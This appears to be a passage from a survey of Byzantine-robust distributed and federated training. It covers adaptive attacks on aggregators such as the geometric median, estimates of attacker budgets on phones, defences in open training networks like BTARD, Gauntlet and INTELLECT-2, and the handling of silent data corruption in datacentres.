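The effect of sign flipping and inner-product manipulation on Muon depends on whether the attack reverses the average message or only shortens it. If five of 25 workers send the negative of the honest mean ḡ, the average of all messages is (20ḡ − 5ḡ)/25 = 0.6ḡ, which is shorter than ḡ but points the same way. Muon's step size doesn't depend on that length, so the attack hardly affects it. If the five workers send −5ḡ instead, the average becomes −0.2ḡ, and Muon takes a full-sized step uphill.

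Malinovsky and colleagues therefore built an attacker that tests its messages on the aggregator before sending them. In each round it proceeds as follows:

1. It reads the honest workers' current momentum and learns how the server will pair the messages.
2. It prepares four candidates: the adaptive attack at 10 and at 30 times its original strength, a variant of the stronger one in which the false messages differ from one another, and −5ḡ.
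3. It runs the geometric median on each candidate together with the honest messages.
4. It sends the candidate whose output agrees least with the honest mean, as measured by their inner product.

They ran this attack on ResNet-18 with Muon, six times with each aggregator.

| Aggregator | No attack | Attack tuned to the geometric median | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 88.7 | 10.0 | 78.7 |
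| Geometric median | 88.1 | 36.5 | 51.7 |

With ten classes, 10.0 per cent accuracy is no better than guessing. With the geometric median, the model kept some of what it had learned, even though the attacker had chosen its messages specifically to defeat that rule. This is strong evidence that a robust aggregator can matter, and that mild attacks can hide the difference it makes. Still, 36.5 per cent is not usable, even though only a fifth of the workers were Byzantine and the method combined worker momentum, pairing and a robust rule.

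The attacker here chose among four candidates, and a more thorough one could do more damage. No experiment can try every vector that the attacker in the proofs may send in a network with 11 million parameters. The measured accuracies are therefore upper limits on the same system's worst-case accuracy.

Malinovsky and colleagues also simulated all 25 workers on a single graphics processor in each image experiment, so no message arrived late and no worker dropped out, although both can happen in a real system. Their main image results come from the checkpoint with the best accuracy on clean validation data, which a server in the standard threat model does not have. The later tests with strong attacks use the final model instead.

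The size of the effects also depends on the task. Under the original adaptive attack, plain SGD, normalised SGD and Muon all kept accuracy above 65 per cent on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they reached 4.4, 10.9 and 61.0 per cent respectively, although the step sizes came from CIFAR-10 and may have suited Muon best. Most of the experimental evidence in this field comes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the largest model in the experiments above has 38 million parameters. It is still unknown how the same defences would perform on models with billions of parameters.

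## Evidence from production federated learning and open training networks

Researchers choose how many workers are Byzantine in an experiment, but nobody knows that number in a deployed system, and operators publish little about attacks on training. The evidence consists mainly of estimates of what an attacker could afford, reports on open training runs, and figures on faulty chips in datacentres, which are the only measured rates.

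### How many phones an attacker could control

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that the share of malicious workers commonly assumed in papers on attacks and defences, 20 to 50 per cent, is far too high. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so 25 per cent would mean 250 million phones. At about $25 a phone, buying them would cost over $6 billion. An attacker who hijacked phones instead would have to evade malware scanners and keep up with changes to the app, and could make money more directly from them through ransomware or bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might reach such a share, but would probably also control the server, which the standard threat model rules out.

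Shejwalkar and colleagues propose lower limits, based on surveys and discussions among practitioners. They consider it plausible that an attacker could corrupt the data on up to 0.1 per cent of phones, or break into up to 0.01 per cent and send false updates from them. For Gboard, these limits amount to a million phones and 100,000 phones respectively. The limits are expert judgements, not measurements. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates unlikely among banks or hospitals that train together, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain the software.

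They simulated such attacks with 1,000 to 34,000 workers, and the server picked 25 to 50 of them at random in each round. The table gives each model's highest accuracy, in per cent, with plain averaging.

| Task | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of phones | False updates from 0.01% of phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
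| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Undefended averaging thus lost at most ten points. The paper's results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about five points with poisoned data and two with false updates, so the figures for that task are uncertain. Each poisoned phone held 20,000 to 50,000 false examples, while an honest phone held roughly 20 to 50 examples. When poisoned phones held at most 100 times as many examples as honest ones, poisoned data had a negligible effect on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even with 1 per cent of phones poisoned.

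Simple defences removed most of the remaining damage. Norm bounding shortens any update longer than a threshold and then averages the updates, which amounts to one step of centred clipping starting from zero. With up to 1 per cent of phones malicious, it kept the loss below one point in most settings. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean did about as well but need more computation. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of phones sending false updates, the loss was less than five points with norm bounding and zero with the other two.

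Some robust rules would do more harm than the attacks in the table. With no attacker, replacing the average with Krum lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6 to 46.9 per cent.

### Rare attacks and unlucky samples

How soon an attacker can stop learning under plain averaging depends on how many phones the server picks per round. An attacker can multiply a false update by an enormous factor, and Shejwalkar and colleagues report that learning stops as soon as the server picks one such phone. If 0.01 per cent of phones are compromised and the server picks 50 per round, this takes 200 rounds on average. Production systems may pick up to 5,000 per round, and at 5,000 it takes two or three rounds.

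The accuracy figures partly hide this danger because they show each run's peak accuracy. A model that learned well for 200 rounds and then collapsed would still score well. The operator could restore an earlier copy, but the next compromised phone would ruin it again. Norm bounding prevents this with almost no overhead, so the simulations support using a lightweight defence more than using none.

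Shejwalkar and colleagues also point out that losing a few points of accuracy can matter commercially and is hard to notice, because the operator does not know what accuracy the model would otherwise have reached. They did not study backdoors, which need not lower ordinary accuracy.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that random selection can give Byzantine workers a majority in some rounds, and *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which the median and Krum failed for this reason. When ten workers are selected per round, at least half of them are Byzantine in about 1.6 rounds per thousand if 10 per cent of the population is Byzantine, and practically never if the share is 0.1 per cent. This problem therefore matters only if malicious workers are far more common than Shejwalkar and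 colleagues think.

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that only 24 per cent tested the setting with many phones and random selection. About 30 per cent used only MNIST, and about 40 per cent used simple attacks that earlier work had shown to be weak. They also ran an attack on a language task with 342,477 Stack Overflow users, and it had no effect on plain averaging. The server picked 50 users in each of 1,500 rounds, so the average user took part 0.2 times, far too rarely for worker momentum or history-based filters to help.

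Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, examined 14 software platforms for federated learning and listed no robust aggregator for 11 of them. They consider 1 to 10 per cent malicious workers realistic, which is at least 100 times the earlier limit for false updates. In their tests, the server picked ten of 100 workers at random each round and used no defence, while attackers saw only one another's past updates. Attacks were less stable and depended more on the dataset than in idealised tests. Several lost their effect or clearly damaged the model's ordinary accuracy, which would make them easier to notice.

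One of their arguments against persistent attacks is weak because colluding workers can take turns. They calculate that a worker with a one-in-ten chance of selection has only a 0.001 per cent chance of taking part in five rounds in a row. But if ten of the 100 workers are malicious, the chance that each of the five rounds includes at least one of them is about 13 per cent.

### Training among strangers

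A phone maker can make it hard to tamper with an official app, but open training networks admit anyone with suitable hardware, and some pay for contributions, which gives people a reason to cheat. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) presents BTARD, a protocol for volunteers who train a model without a central server. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a scoring scheme that the Templar network used to train Templar-1B, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that the same network trained later. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, taken by the company Prime Intellect.

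| System | What a worker sends | How the system combines messages | Main defence | Attacks and faults reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTARD | Plain gradient | Centred clipping, followed by momentum | Random recomputation and bans | Simulated attacks only |
| Templar-1B | Compressed local momentum | Mean of 15 messages of equal length, then the sign | Scoring and payment | Some Byzantine workers, without a count |
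| Covenant-72B | Compressed result of 30 local steps | Mean of up to 20 messages, scaled by the median length | Scoring and payment | Rejected messages, without a count by cause |
| INTELLECT-2 | Text that the model generated | A trusted cluster computes all gradients | Verification and penalties | Unstable training and a suspected software fault |

BTARD is the only one of the four that uses an aggregator from the robust-learning literature. Because momentum comes after aggregation, it does not stop small, repeated biases, and the protocol instead checks the work:

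1. A public random seed determines each worker's mini-batch. The worker computes the gradient and publishes a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if the gradient did.
2. Each worker combines one portion of everyone's gradients with centred clipping.
3. A joint random draw, which no worker can predict, picks some workers as validators and others as their targets. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient.
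4. If the result does not match the hash, the validator accuses the target. All workers then repeat the computation and ban whichever of the two lied.

In tests on CIFAR-10, seven of 16 workers were Byzantine and began to attack at step 1,000. The others had usually banned them all within 150 steps. With one validator per step, an honest worker has only about a 4 per cent chance of checking a given attacker at each step, but the attacker's chance of going unchecked for 150 steps is about 0.3 per cent. One validator was enough for every attack except A Little Is Enough, which needed two to guarantee recovery. Two validators use an eighth of the total computation. Gorbunov and colleagues also trained a language model, ALBERT-large, on 16 machines with seven attackers, and training recovered.

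Like other schemes that repeat computations, BTARD suits public text or images but not private records.

Gauntlet tests whether a worker's update is useful instead of recomputing it. A validator measures the model's loss on a small batch of data, applies one worker's update and measures the loss again. The difference is that worker's score. Single scores are very noisy, and in the Templar-1B run each validator could test only five workers per round, so validators kept a running rating of each worker based on how that worker ranked against others. The best-rated workers contributed to the model, and all workers received cryptocurrency tokens according to their scores.

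The validator also has to detect workers who copy other workers' updates. It assigns each worker its own data for the round and compares how much the worker's update improves the model on that data and on random data. An honest update should help more on the assigned data, whereas a copied one should help about equally on both.

Lidin and colleagues rejected more sophisticated robust aggregators because many add considerable overhead or slow convergence. Instead, they scale all messages to the same length before averaging, and report that this greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine workers. Their momentum resembles the worker momentum in the theory, but each worker subtracts what it has already sent from its running sum, so the theorems do not directly apply. They acknowledge that the scoring may miss malicious behaviour, and that a worker can send one harmful message before its rating falls.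 An update that lowers the loss on ordinary text while adding a backdoor could also score well.

In the training of Covenant-72B, each worker took 30 steps on batches of 192 text sequences before sending a message. Each message therefore pools 5,760 sequences, which reduces gradient noise without any momentum across rounds. On average, 24.4 workers submitted a message per round and the system used 16.9 of these messages. The difference of 7.5 can't be read as an attack rate, because it includes poor or faulty updates and the network deliberately kept more workers active than it needed.

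The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. So a large open run can produce a working model with averaging and scoring alone. The run is weaker evidence about resistance to a determined attacker, because Lidin and colleagues report no staged attacks, and each worker needed at least eight high-end B200 processors. They note that two earlier runs over the internet, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, admitted only approved participants.

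INTELLECT-2 was open to anyone, but outsiders sent no gradients, so there were none from untrusted workers to aggregate. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favours its successful answers. Outsiders' machines generated the answers, and Prime Intellect's own cluster computed the gradients. Generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so outsiders could still do most of the work.

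Each worker attached a compact record of the model's internal activations to its answers. A validator can recompute these activations up to 100 times faster than the worker generated the text, because it processes the whole text at once rather than word by word. Producing the record slowed workers by only about 1 per cent. Other checks caught workers who cut answers short, used a smaller model or picked easy problems. Workers who failed a check were penalised financially and removed. Jaghouar and colleagues list a check that the rewards workers report lie within fixed bounds, but that check alone would not catch a worker who marks a wrong answer as right.

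The reported problems came from training itself. Gradients grew over time in large models, and training collapsed with an automatic code optimiser, probably because one piece of the code it generated was faulty.

### Faulty chips in datacentres

The workers in a company's own datacentre are trustworthy, but their chips sometimes fail. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without an error message. To the rest of the system, the chip is then equivalent to a Byzantine worker, although no attacker is involved. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traces most cases in large training runs to hidden hardware defects that appear only under certain conditions or after long use.

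In *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, Google expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the system repeated about 0.25 per cent of training steps for suspected corruption, and that 6 per cent of those repeats revealed a genuine hardware fault, or about one training step in 6,700.

Google responds by detecting and repairing faults. When a step looks suspicious, the system reruns it in a way that should give an identical result, and compares checksums from each chip to find the faulty one. On earlier runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat many steps. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes the usual practice as finding the cause, reassigning machines and reloading a saved copy of the model. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) likewise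 describes production practice as detecting the faulty machine, removing it and rolling back.

Operators have good reasons to prefer repeating some computations to using robust aggregation. They own the data, so they can repeat a computation and recover the exact result, whereas a robust aggregator adds some error to every step. Repeating 0.25 per cent of steps also takes much less work than doing every computation three times, as DRACO requires to tolerate one faulty worker. Most robust rules also need each worker's gradient separately, while large systems usually add the gradients up as they pass between machines. Finally, the theory assumes a reliable server, but in a datacentre a defective chip may be one that combines the gradients.

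Detection works only if the corruption leaves a visible sign. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* found that the loss can look normal while the parameters drift from their correct values. The rate of one step in 6,700 includes only faults that first looked suspicious, so the true rate may be higher.

Newer research also relies on recomputation. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) detect potentially harmful updates and repeat the latest training step, which worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that errors cause especially persistent damage in the part of a language model that computes how strongly each word attends to the others. Their method always recomputes that part and monitors or rescales others, which adds 1.65 to 6.76 per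 cent to the running time.

### Which assumptions hold in practice

The standard threat model fits each kind of system only in part.

| Assumption | Phones | Templar network | Datacentre |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server does not know who is Byzantine | Holds | Holds until scores reveal it | Holds until a repeated step reveals it |
| The same workers stay Byzantine | Doubtful, since the sample changes every round | Doubtful, since workers come and go | Roughly holds until repair |
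| The server has no trusted data | Often holds | Does not hold | Does not hold |
| The attacker sees the current honest messages | Unlikely | Possible | No attacker |
| Fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine | Very likely overall | Not guaranteed | Very likely |

Trusted data make the largest difference. The Templar network trains on public text, so a validator can test an update directly instead of comparing it with the others. On phones, comparison is still the main option, but some federated systems prevent even that to protect privacy. They use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot compute a median or run Krum, which both need the individual updates.

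The attacker's knowledge varies just as much between systems. Chen and colleagues argue that a malicious phone can hardly use honest updates from the current round, because it would have to wait for the slowest of them and might miss the deadline. Templar workers, by contrast, upload their messages to storage that all participants can read. Lidin and colleagues designed their copying test for workers who copy another worker's message and post it before the round closes. The mimic attack works the same way, but here the motive is payment.

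The theory also assumes that at most f workers are Byzantine, but in an open network one person can register under many names. BTARD requires newcomers to compute honest gradients for many rounds before their work counts. Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score from each worker's score and squares the result before dividing the payments. One worker 10 points above the lowest score therefore earns ten times as much as ten workers 1 point above it combined, which encourages people to pool hardware under one name. Under both rules, gaining more influence takes more computing power, but neither rule protects the network if an attacker owns most of the hardware and is willing to forgo the payments.
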